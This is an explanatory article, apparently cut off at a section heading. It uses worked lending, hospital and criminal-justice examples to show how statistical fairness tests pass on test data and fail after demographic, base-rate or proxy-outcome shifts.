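# How a fairness test can pass before launch and fail when the population changes

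## Fairness criteria, test data and changes of population

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to screen, score or rank people, for example to choose which loan applications to examine more closely or which patients a nurse calls first. These models learn from past records and can treat some groups worse than others, so many organisations run a fairness test before launch. The test compares the model's results for a protected group (people who share a characteristic such as sex, race, age band or nationality) with its results for others. The test has to use past data, and the people in those data are the test population. The people the model is used on after launch are the deployment population.

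Suppose a lender has a model that flags loan applications likely to end in default. A flagged applicant has to send extra documents and wait weeks longer. The lender tests the model on 1,000 women and 1,000 men from its files. The model wrongly flagged 10% of the women who repaid and 10% of the men who repaid, so it passes the fairness test.

The lender then starts offering the loan through a pensioners' association. In the test data, 200 of the 1,000 women were over 60; among the new applicants, 600 of every 1,000 women are. The model wrongly flags 5% of the younger women who would repay and 30% of the women over 60 who would repay, perhaps because many of the older women have little credit history in their own name. The model has not changed, and these two rates are the same as in the test. Women in both age bands repay equally often in this example, so the new age mix raises the average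 rate for women from 10% to 20%. The men's rate stays at 10% because the model errs equally often for men of every age.

The tested criterion, which the lender computed, was an equal rate of wrong flags for women and men. The intended criterion, which the lender or the public cares about, was presumably that everyone who would repay has the same risk of being wrongly flagged. The tested criterion did not include a separate comparison for women over 60.

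### From a score to a decision

Most screening models compute a score that rises with the estimated chance of the outcome, then flag everyone whose score is above a threshold. When the outcome is failure to repay a loan, raising the threshold flags fewer people who would repay but misses more who would not. A single threshold is appealing because people with the same score get the same decision. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that it is also the most profitable rule, provided the score estimates the true probability well and an error costs the same whoever it affects. But a single threshold usually fails the fairness criteria below. Meeting them usually requires a separate threshold for each group, according to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026).

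Here are the lender's test results, with men defaulting twice as often as women:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaulted, and the model flagged them (true positives) | 75 | 150 |
| Defaulted, and the model missed them (false negatives) | 25 | 50 |
| Repaid, but the model flagged them (false positives) | 90 | 80 |
| Repaid, and the model let them through (true negatives) | 810 | 720 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 |

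All the usual measures are fractions calculated from these cells. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups on the measure the tester has chosen, and a gap of zero means the criterion holds.

| Measure | Fraction | Women | Men | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate, or prevalence | defaulters ÷ everyone | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| True positive rate | flagged defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 75% | 75% | 0 |
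| False positive rate | flagged repayers ÷ all repayers | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| False positive share | flagged repayers ÷ everyone | 9% | 8% | 1 point |
| Flag rate | all flagged ÷ everyone | 16.5% | 23% | 6.5 points |
| Positive predictive value | flagged defaulters ÷ all flagged | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

The base rate describes the groups, not the model. The model meets equalized odds, which requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced that criterion and a weaker one, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates. The model fails demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates. It also fails predictive parity, which requires flags to be correct equally often in each group. About two-thirds of flagged men default, compared with fewer than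 half of flagged women.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that error rates fit the position of a person who knows she would repay and wants to know how often people like her are wrongly flagged, while predictive value fits that of a loan officer deciding how much to trust a flag. Demographic parity ignores the outcome, which makes it useful where nobody records outcomes or the records are skewed, but also leads to the main objection to it. As Hardt and colleagues argue, a lender could meet demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another in equal proportion, while a perfect predictor would fail it whenever base rates differ. Demographic parity can also improve while error rates get worse. In the pensioner example, the model flags 255 of every 1,000 women after the move, which shrinks the gap in flag rates from 6.5 percentage points to 2.5,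 but the rate of wrong flags among women who would repay doubles over the same months.

### Why the criteria conflict

When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot meet all these criteria at once, and the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the measures together in one equation, where p is the base rate and PPV the positive predictive value:

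false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

For the lender's women this gives 0.111 × 1.2 × 0.75, which is 10%. Now suppose the lender wants a flag to mean the same for both sexes, and so raises the women's predictive value to the men's 65% while still catching 75% of defaulters. On the right-hand side, only p/(1 − p) then differs between women and men, so their false positive rates must differ too. The women's rate drops to 4.4% while the men's stays at 10%, which means the lender has achieved predictive parity but no longer satisfies equalized odds.

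This equation explains the best-known dispute about a fairness test, which concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both statements were correct. In the Florida county whose data ProPublica used, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova showed that when rates differ like this, any cutoff that gives predictive parity must produce unequal error rates.

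Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required scores to match the true probabilities in each group, and people with the same outcome to have the same average score in every group. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is close to true.

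Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) consider a bank with 8,000 mortgage applicants, of whom 33% of the older workers and 10% of the younger ones would repay on time. In their opening example, the bank's model meets both criteria by preselecting 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both age groups, which is no better than a lottery. They show that when base rates are unequal, only a random classifier can satisfy both criteria.

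Adding more criteria to the test does not solve this problem. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another, even when the groups have equal base rates. The theorem is less damning than it may sound, because the violated criterion is a mathematical construction (the function on which the two groups' data differ most) and may not correspond to anything people care about. A tester therefore has to choose what to protect and write the choice down.

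### What a complete criterion fixes

"The model is fair to women" is not yet something one can test. To make it testable, the lender has to settle seven things.

- The outcome, and how it gets recorded. Default could mean one missed payment or a written-off loan. In pretrial risk tools the outcome is usually re-arrest, which depends on the police as well as on the defendant.
- The groups and subgroups. The lender compared women with men and left age out.
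- The error that counts. A wrong flag harms the applicant; a missed defaulter harms the lender, and perhaps also the borrower who cannot repay.
- The denominator. The same wrong flags give equal rates (10% and 10%) when divided by the people who repaid, and unequal shares (9% and 8%) when divided by everyone, a choice that mattered in Amsterdam's screening of welfare applicants, described later.
- The threshold. Chouldechova defines predictive parity and equal error rates "at a threshold", so a pass at one cutoff is no promise about another. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), on face recognition, therefore recomputes its measures across a range of thresholds.
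- The tolerance, meaning how large a gap the lender will accept.
- The reference population: which people, where, and in which years. The lender's files may not even represent its past applicants, since it can observe repayment only from people to whom it lent.

If a criterion leaves any of these unspecified, two people can test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it passes.

Setting the tolerance involves choices that can change the test's result, including which rates to compare. A common convention is the four-fifths rule from US employment law. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. In the lender's test, the model lets through 77% of men and 83.5% of women, a ratio of 92%, which is well above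 that threshold. But if the test compares the rates at which the model flags women and men (16.5% and 23%), the ratio is 72%, which is below it.

The amount of test data also limits how small a gap a test can detect. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) accepts any gap up to a limit set in advance, and certifies a violation only when the data show a gap beyond that limit. With 900 women and 800 men who repaid, the lender's measured gap of zero has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the test cannot enforce a tolerance of one point. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) makes the same point about managers, who can state a clear requirement long before they have enough data to tell a policy that narrowly meets it from one that narrowly fails. That paper defines a fairness specification as a measure plus a tolerated gap, a definition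 the pensioner example would satisfy and still go wrong.

Choices that a fairness test leaves open can greatly change its result. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 models on US census data to predict who has public health insurance. They scored every model in 28 ways, always using the equalized-odds gap by race, which runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. They varied only whether to compare each racial group separately or pool all minorities, whether to leave out some small groups, and which part of the population to test on (one city, for example, or citizens only). For 94.51% of the models, the gap varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model with a mid-range spread scored 0.638 under the default evaluation and 0 under another. Some of this spread probably reflects tiny groups, since the measure takes the largest gap between any two groups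 and the smallest racial category made up about 0.01% of the data. In a group of only a few people, an error rate of 0% or 100% can easily occur by chance. Even so, the results show that specifying the measure alone does little to determine the score, and a developer who wanted a pass could search for an evaluation that gave one. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) recommends that evaluation designers document their choices and the reasons for them.

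Many teams do not yet test fairness closely enough to run into these problems. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), some practitioners said they had no fairness measure, and others inferred fairness from general measures such as accuracy. A team that checked only accuracy would be reassured by the lender's model, which is 88.5% accurate for women and 87% for men.

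### How a population can change

The reference population is the part of a fairness test that can become outdated without anyone deciding to change it. Researchers distinguish several kinds of population change by what changes and what stays the same.

In a demographic shift, the shares of some groups change while people within each of those groups stay statistically the same. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022) introduced the term and warned that earlier methods' fairness assurances often fail under such a shift. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) give the simple example of a model that accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another. Its overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, while each group's own rate stays the same. The lender's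 problem therefore required a shift within one of the groups it compared, from younger women to older ones.

Base rates can also change within groups. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that trains a disease model on data from 2019. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group but not in another, yet within each group, neither sick nor healthy patients look different from their earlier counterparts. A later section covers which fairness measures still hold after such a change.

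Covariate shift occurs when people's features change but the relationship between features and outcome stays the same. In a downturn, for example, more applicants have low incomes and high debts, but applicants with any given income and debt repay as often as before.

A change in how outcomes are recorded is harder to spot. If the lender starts to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days of missed payments instead of 90, applicants with the same files and behaviour as before have a higher recorded default rate. If police begin to patrol one district more heavily, re-arrests there can rise with no rise in crime. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) uses the term concept shift for changes in the link between features and outcome, which also include real changes, such as patients coming to respond differently to a drug.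 Recording changes and real changes can look identical in a data set, so a tester has to find out how the records were made.

Barrainkua and colleagues think that most real shifts combine several of these changes. The lender's would too, because pensioners differ from its old customers in age, income and probably how often they default. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) lists two causes of shift: deploying a decision rule, and reusing an old rule on new people without retraining. As an example of the first, if members of the pensioners' association hear that women wait weeks for an answer, the women with other options will stop applying, and the fairness gap will change again. Such change over time in a system already in use is called fairness drift.

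## How unnamed groups and stand-in outcomes let a test pass

In the pensioner example, the women's false positive rate doubled although the model treated women of any given age exactly as before. That can happen because a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. For a group with two subgroups:

group's false positive rate = (share of subgroup 1 × its rate) + (share of subgroup 2 × its rate)

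These are shares of the people in the rate's denominator. The lender's false positive rate weights each subgroup by its number of repayers, the true positive rate by its number of defaulters, and the flag rate by its full size.

Suppose the model screens two groups of loan applicants, A and B. Among the people in A who would repay, it wrongly flags 10% of those under 30 and 30% of those aged 30 and over. Among the people in B who would repay, it wrongly flags 20% of each age band.

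| Ages of the repayers in group A | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% under 30 | 14% | 20% | −6 points |
| Half under 30, half older (the test data) | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 80% aged 30 and over | 26% | 20% | +6 points |

The model passes on the test data because A's two rates, one ten points below B's and the other ten points above, cancel out. They do so only when the age bands are the same size. Each ten points added to the older share of A's applicants adds two points to A's overall rate, since the bands' rates are 20 points apart. The model therefore disadvantages A if A's applicants get older and favours A if they get younger. A lender that knows only that the model passed cannot tell which group would be harmed by a change in its customers.

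The unfairness existed before the shift. On the test data, older repayers in A faced a rate ten points higher than older repayers in B, and younger repayers in A faced a rate ten points lower than younger repayers in B. A fairness test that compared the groups within each age band would have failed before launch.

A's false positive rate can change even if the number of older applicants stays the same. Suppose A has 500 applicants in each age band, and the default rate rises from 10% to 40% among older applicants but stays at 10% among younger ones. A then has 450 younger and 300 older repayers, so the older share of repayers falls from 50% to 40% and A's false positive rate falls from 20% to 18%.

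A gap can also open when both groups age together. If B has the reverse pattern, 30% for younger repayers and 10% for older ones, the test still shows 20% for both groups. But if the share of older repayers rises to 80% in both groups, A's rate rises to 26% and B's falls to 14%, a gap of 12 points. The gap stays at zero for every shared age mix only if the two groups' rates match within each age band. If one group can age without the other, the rates must also match across bands.

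### The formal definition of demographic shift

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* turns this into a definition by separating two attributes that are easy to run together. Each person has features X, an outcome Y, a fairness attribute S (the one on which the test compares people) and a demographic attribute T (the one whose shares change). A demographic shift has occurred between the test and deployment populations if

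- Pr(T = t) differs between them for at least one value t, and
- Pr(X, Y, S | T = t) is the same in both for every t.

In the example, S is membership of A or B, and T is the age band. The second condition requires the population within each age band to stay statistically the same, including the share who belong to A and the share who repay.

The model is fair if some measure g is zero or less. Here g could be the gap in false positive rates minus a tolerance of two points. A's false positive rate is a sum over age bands:

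Σ Pr(T = t | S = A, Y = 0) × Pr(flag | S = A, Y = 0, T = t)

The second factor describes people within one age band, so the definition holds it fixed. The first factor is that band's weight among A's repayers. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to Pr(T = t) × Pr(S = A, Y = 0 | T = t), so it changes whenever the band's share of applicants changes. So g depends on these shares, and a value below zero at one set of shares does not limit its value at another. In the example, g is −2 points on the test data and +4 points once 80% of applicants are 30 or over.

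More test data would not help with this. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of g at the test population's shares, but a guarantee with 95% or 99% confidence still applies only to those shares. The same paper presents Shifty, a training algorithm designed to extend the guarantee to other shares. A later section covers its experiments.

Whether a change meets the definition depends on the choice of T. If only A's applicants get older, the proportion of older applicants who belong to A changes too, which breaks the second condition for T = age. The definition still works if T combines group and age band, as it must in the pensioner example, where only the women's ages changed. T can also be the same attribute as S. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses "demographic shift" in this narrower sense, to mean a change in the shares of the sensitive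 groups. Such a change alone doesn't affect each group's own rate, so the gap stays the same, as in Taturyan and colleagues' example. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether a demographic shift threatens equalized odds only because they define the shift differently.

### When the test population is wrong from the first day

The two populations can differ at launch because the lender tests the model on records of people it approved but uses it on everyone who applies. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies what happens when developers correct a model for fairness on such data. The averaging formula shows how the correction can backfire.

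Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of repayers with a long credit record and 50% of those with a short one, in both group A and group B. Half of the applicants in each group who would repay have a short record, so the true false positive rate is 30% for both groups. In the past, loan officers turned away most people in A with short records but approved applicants from B equally often whether their records were long or short. As a result, only 10% of A's repayers in the lender's files had short records. The false positive rate in those files is 14% for A and 30% for B, so the model appears to favour A.

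The lender tries to correct this by lowering the threshold for A until the test shows 30% for both groups. Suppose this adds 16 points to each of A's rates, making them 26% and 66%. The model now passes the test on the files, but among all applicants who would repay, it wrongly flags 46% of A and 30% of B. The change has created a 16-point gap where there was none, against the group that the loan officers had already treated more harshly.

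Kallus and Zhou prove that, under fairly general conditions, if past decision-makers gave one group less benefit of the doubt, a model adjusted to equal opportunity on the surviving records disadvantages that group again. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the adjusted model always applied a stricter standard to the disadvantaged group than the full data would have justified. They report a similar pattern in New York police stop-and-frisk records. Their remedy is to reweight the records to match the target population, which requires benchmark data on that population.

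### Fairness gerrymandering

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named the general problem of subgroups that cancel out "fairness gerrymandering". In their starting example, half the population is Black and half is white, and each race is evenly split between men and women. A model selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It meets demographic parity by race and by gender because it selects 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of Black people and 50% of white people, even though it selects no Black women and no white men. If the true outcome is a coin flip unrelated to race or gender, the model's error rates are also equal by race and by gender.

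Under the averaging formula, a change in the share of men among applicants can turn that pass into a failure. If 80% of the Black applicants in deployment are men, the model selects 80% of Black applicants but still 50% of white ones.

Despite the name, this can happen without anyone intending it. A training method that maximises accuracy subject to equal averages can often meet that constraint with the least loss of accuracy by moving errors from one subgroup to another. Kearns and colleagues found violations of this kind when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites experiments from 2019 in which common ways of making models fairer often met the constraint for each attribute alone but violated it substantially for combinations of attributes. So models can have this fault even after developers try to correct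 them.

Requiring equal treatment of every conceivable subgroup is not an option, because one conceivable subgroup is "the people this model got wrong", and any imperfect model is unfair to them. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a reasonably simple rule on the protected attributes can pick out. They also weight each violation by the subgroup's size. For false positives, a model passes at tolerance γ if, for every such subgroup,

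(subgroup's repayers as a share of everyone) × |overall false positive rate − subgroup's rate| ≤ γ

The size term stops groups that are too small to measure from deciding the result, but it also makes the result depend on the test population. Suppose a subgroup makes up 2% of applicants, and the model wrongly flags 60% of its repayers, compared with 20% for everyone else. If 90% of all applicants repay, the left-hand side is about 0.007, and the model passes at γ = 0.01. If the subgroup grows to 30% of applicants, the left-hand side rises to about 0.076 and the same model fails. Even a test that names the subgroup can pass the model while the subgroup is small, which is when a later shift can make the most difference.

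Some subgroups are missing from the records. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes models that treat Hispanic patients as one group, although Mexican, Puerto Rican and other Hispanic patients may differ in ways that matter to the prediction. A hospital that records only "Hispanic" cannot compare a model's results across these subgroups. A model that passes in a city where most Hispanic patients are Mexican could therefore fail in one where most are Puerto Rican.

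### Underspecification

In the age example, half of A is younger and half is older, so the test result shows only that the younger and older rates average 20%. They could be 10% and 30%, 20% and 20%, or 40% and 0%. Models with these pairs all get the same test result but behave very differently once A's age mix changes.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the same situation for prediction in general. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which developers take from the same source as the training data and set aside for testing. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the result can depend on the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting point.

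Their simplest case is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 with ten infectious days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the standard equations, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 40% in the second.

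In a larger experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used genetic data from the UK Biobank to build 1,000 versions of a polygenic risk score, a formula that adds up the effects of many genetic variants, to predict the pressure inside a person's eye. Many variants occur together so regularly that one predicts about as well as another, so each version used a different selection from the same clusters of variants. All 1,000 performed similarly on a British test set. On people the researchers classed as "non-British", performance varied far more, and a version's rank on the British set was almost no guide to its rank on the other (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match). The version chosen by a standard method did no better than the rest. The experiment measured prediction error, not a fairness gap, but a developer who picked a version by its British test score would have been choosing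 almost at random for the non-British group.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where good test performance and good behaviour conflict. For example, a skin-cancer model may rely on surgeons' ink marks around suspicious lesions. The marks help it on past images, so removing its dependence on them lowers its test score. With underspecification, improving a model's behaviour may not lower its test score. If a model with rates of 20% and 20% in group A exists and is as accurate as the one with 10% and 30%, the lender could have found it by training several models and comparing them by age band.

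Test data can also fail to distinguish between two fairness criteria. If every applicant in the test data were under 30, any model would pass both or neither of "equal false positive rates for A and B" and "equal false positive rates for A and B in each age band". A pass would not show which of the two the lender had secured. The same ambiguity arises when the test measures one outcome as a stand-in for another that nobody recorded.

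### Health spending as a stand-in for need

The best-documented example of a stand-in outcome comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The score was meant to find people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, which is easy to measure from insurance claims. It did not use race as an input.

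The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score passed the test on cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%). It failed when the outcome was health. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated Black patients' need for care.

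Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how this affected selection by simulating a swap of healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swap raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model trained on total cost, 21.0% in the one trained on avoidable costs, and 26.7% in the one trained on chronic conditions. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so overall accuracy gave little reason to prefer one outcome over another.

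The problem here was a bad proxy within one population, not a population shift. The comparison that passed and the one that failed used the same patients, hospital and years. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and found the same bias. A new version that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the bias by 84%. None of this is evidence that the score was once fair on need and later became unfair.

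In this case, a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured outcome and cleared the model, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for finding such distorted outcomes early, by comparing how easily a model learns each candidate outcome for each group. The method could pick out the less biased outcome using a sample of 1,024 patients from the same case, about 3% of the available data, but it can only compare outcomes that have been recorded.

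Adding information to a model can raise its test score while making it worse at predicting the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But heavy policing also makes that person's next arrest more likely. Adding neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime, and a developer who can measure only arrests would see the test score go up. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise, the problem disappears and extra information generally helps.

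### When the link between the stand-in and the real outcome changes

A population shift can turn a good stand-in outcome into a bad one. The following case is hypothetical, since Obermeyer and colleagues did not observe such a change.

Suppose a hospital system develops a score based mainly on the previous year's spending, in a region where everyone gets the care they need. Spending there tracks need exactly, so a test on spending and a test on need give the same result, and the score passes both. The hospital system then introduces the score in a second region, where patients in group A get only 70% of the care they need and patients in group B get all of it. The cutoff for extra support is $10,000.

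A member of B who needs $10,000 of care reaches the cutoff. A member of A with the same need receives $7,000 of care and scores below it. To reach $10,000 of spending, a member of A has to need about $14,300 of care (10,000 ÷ 0.7), and so be about 43% sicker than the member of B, measuring sickness by the cost of the care needed. The extra sickness required grows faster than the shortfall in care. It is 11% if members of A receive 90% of the care they need, and 100% if they receive half.

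The premise is plausible, because cost reflects conditions that vary between places. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* lists access, insurance coverage, referral patterns and clinicians' responsiveness among the things that affect it. Other stand-in outcomes also depend on local practice. Nazer and colleagues point out that communities with frequent cancer screening record more cancer than underserved ones, so a model that directs screening to places with high recorded rates would send more to communities that already have plenty.

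In the age example, the lender could have found the problem by repeating its original test on new applicants, which would have shown 26% against 20%. Repeating the original test would not reveal the problem here, because members of A and B with the same score still go on to have the same spending in the second region, so the score passes the spending test again.

The result can be even more misleading if the score relies on diagnoses instead of past spending, and doctors diagnose both groups equally well. Members of A then get scores that reflect their need, but cost 30% less than predicted. In a test on spending, the score would appear to overestimate A's risk. If the hospital group scaled A's scores down to match their spending, it would introduce the 43% penalty itself. To avoid that, it needs a measure of illness that does not depend on how much care people received. The blood pressure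 and blood sugar readings that Obermeyer and colleagues compared come closer to this than spending does, although hospitals have them only for patients who came in to be tested.

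## Which fairness criteria survive which population changes

The gaps in the last section opened because something changed inside a group, such as its age mix or the care its members received. If only the sizes of the groups change, each group keeps the same flag rate, error rates and predictive value, so the gaps between groups stay the same.

The overall rate does move, and Taturyan and colleagues show that it moves along a straight line. Suppose a model accepts a share r₀ of group 0 and a share r₁ of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share s of the population. Then

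overall acceptance rate = r₀ + s × (r₁ − r₀)

With their acceptance rates of 80% and 40%, the overall acceptance rate is 0.8 − 0.4s, where s is group 1's share, so it falls four points for every ten points added to that share. The slope is the demographic parity gap, so a model meets demographic parity exactly when its overall acceptance rate stays the same whatever the groups' shares. They prove a matching result for equal opportunity, using the overall true positive rate and group 1's share of the people for whom the outcome is true.

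This result holds only if the threshold is fixed. An agency that can investigate only 500 cases a month flags the 500 highest-scoring cases, so if a high-scoring group grows, the cutoff rises for everyone. Both groups' error rates then change, usually by different amounts.

Group sizes also rarely change without other changes in the population. Taturyan and colleagues designed a method to keep the acceptance rate level. When they trained income models on Californian census data and applied them to 11 other states, the method's acceptance rate still varied somewhat with the share of white residents. They attribute this to the states differing in more than racial composition.

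### Base rates change within a group

Recall the hypothetical hospital of Asiaee and Aryan, where a disease becomes more common in one group while neither its sick nor its healthy patients look any different from before. Suppose the hospital's model flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones in both groups, and 30% of each group is sick at the time of the test. Write p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The flagged people in a group are its flagged sick members plus its flagged healthy members, so

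flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

positive predictive value = p × TPR ÷ flag rate

In the test, both groups have a flag rate of 38% (0.24 + 0.14). Then the base rate in group A rises to 50%.

| | Group B throughout | Group A at the test | Group A later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 38% | 38% | 50% |
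| Positive predictive value | 63% | 63% | 80% |

The model still meets equalized odds but now fails demographic parity by 12 points and predictive parity by 17. It met all three in the pre-launch test, which an imperfect model can do only when base rates are equal. The hospital now has to choose between the criteria, which it may never have had to do before launch.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalized odds always survives a change of this kind. The model's score depends only on a patient's features and group. There are now more sick patients in A, but they have the same mix of features as before, so 80% of them still score above the threshold. The proof covers separate thresholds for each group and still holds if the groups' sizes change at the same time.

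Equalized odds survives the rise in sickness in group A if nobody adjusts the model, but a sensible update can break it. Suppose the hospital's scores matched patients' true chances of being sick before the share of sick patients in A rose from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient in A with a given score is sick have since gone up by a factor of (0.5/0.5) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or 2.33, so a patient who scores 30% now has a 50% chance of being sick. If the hospital corrects A's scores and keeps its threshold at 50%, it starts to flag everyone in A whose old score was 30% or more. It then catches more of A's sick patients but also wrongly flags more of A's healthy ones, so A's error rates no longer match B's.

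Predictive parity is the most fragile of the three criteria when the outcome is rare. With the same error rates as above, raising the base rate from 1% to 5% raises the predictive value from 4% to 17%, but the flag rate only from 21% to 23%. Someone who monitored only flag rates would see almost no difference between groups with these two base rates, although a flag is more than four times as likely to be correct in the group with the higher one.

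In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the demographic parity gap grew from near zero to over 0.2 as base rates moved apart, while the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, ran a similar test on models trained to hide group membership. They trained one model to remove all information about the group from its internal representation of each person, a method some developers use to produce demographic parity on the test population. When they changed the base rates, its parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. They trained another to hide group membership only among people with the same outcome, which produces equalized odds. Its equalized odds gap changed little, from 0.05 to 0.03, but its parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

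Both teams built the change into their data and held everything else fixed, so these results confirm the algebra but are not evidence that real populations change this way.

### When demographic parity can hold twice

Asiaee and Aryan also prove an impossibility theorem: apart from two exceptions, a model cannot meet demographic parity both before and after base rates change. The proof takes one line. When a group's base rate changes, its flag rate changes by

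change in base rate × (TPR − FPR)

Parity holds both before and after the change only if this product is the same for both groups. If the model flags people with and without the outcome equally often, both products are zero, but the model is useless. Otherwise, the base rates must change in exactly the right proportion. In the hospital, TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, so when A's base rate rises by 20 points, parity survives only if B's does too. If the model were better at telling sick from healthy patients in B, flagging 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, B's base rate would have to rise by 15 points instead.

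When both base rates change by the same ratio, demographic parity is preserved only if the groups also have equal false positive rates. The paper's explanation of the second exception omits this condition. In the hospital example, group A has a base rate of 30% and the better-predicted group B has a base rate of 35%, and both have a flag rate of 38%. If both base rates double, the flag rate rises to 56% for A and 66% for B.

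Most testers don't require exact parity. With a tolerance of five points, the hospital would still pass until A's base rate had risen by about eight points (8.3 × 0.6 = 5), if B's stayed the same.

Asiaee and Aryan prove a similar theorem for predictive parity and describe the exceptional case as a nonlinear constraint. It becomes simpler in terms of odds, because

odds that a flag is correct = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

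Since the second factor stays fixed, predictive parity holds before and after the change only if the odds of the outcome grow by the same factor in both groups. For rare outcomes, this means that both base rates must grow by about the same percentage. In the hospital, the odds grew by a factor of 2.33 in A and did not grow in B.

A hospital that has to meet demographic parity can reset its thresholds after the population changes. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that estimates the new base rates from patients whose outcomes are still unknown, corrects the scores and then chooses new thresholds. In a simulation, this cut the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, though resetting the thresholds without the correction did nearly as well (0.023). The equalized odds gap, measured as the sum of the differences in the two error rates, rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, and accuracy fell by about two percentage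 points. Parikh and colleagues point out that under demographic parity, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, so a model whose error rates add up to less than that has to lose some accuracy to meet parity.

### The false positive share

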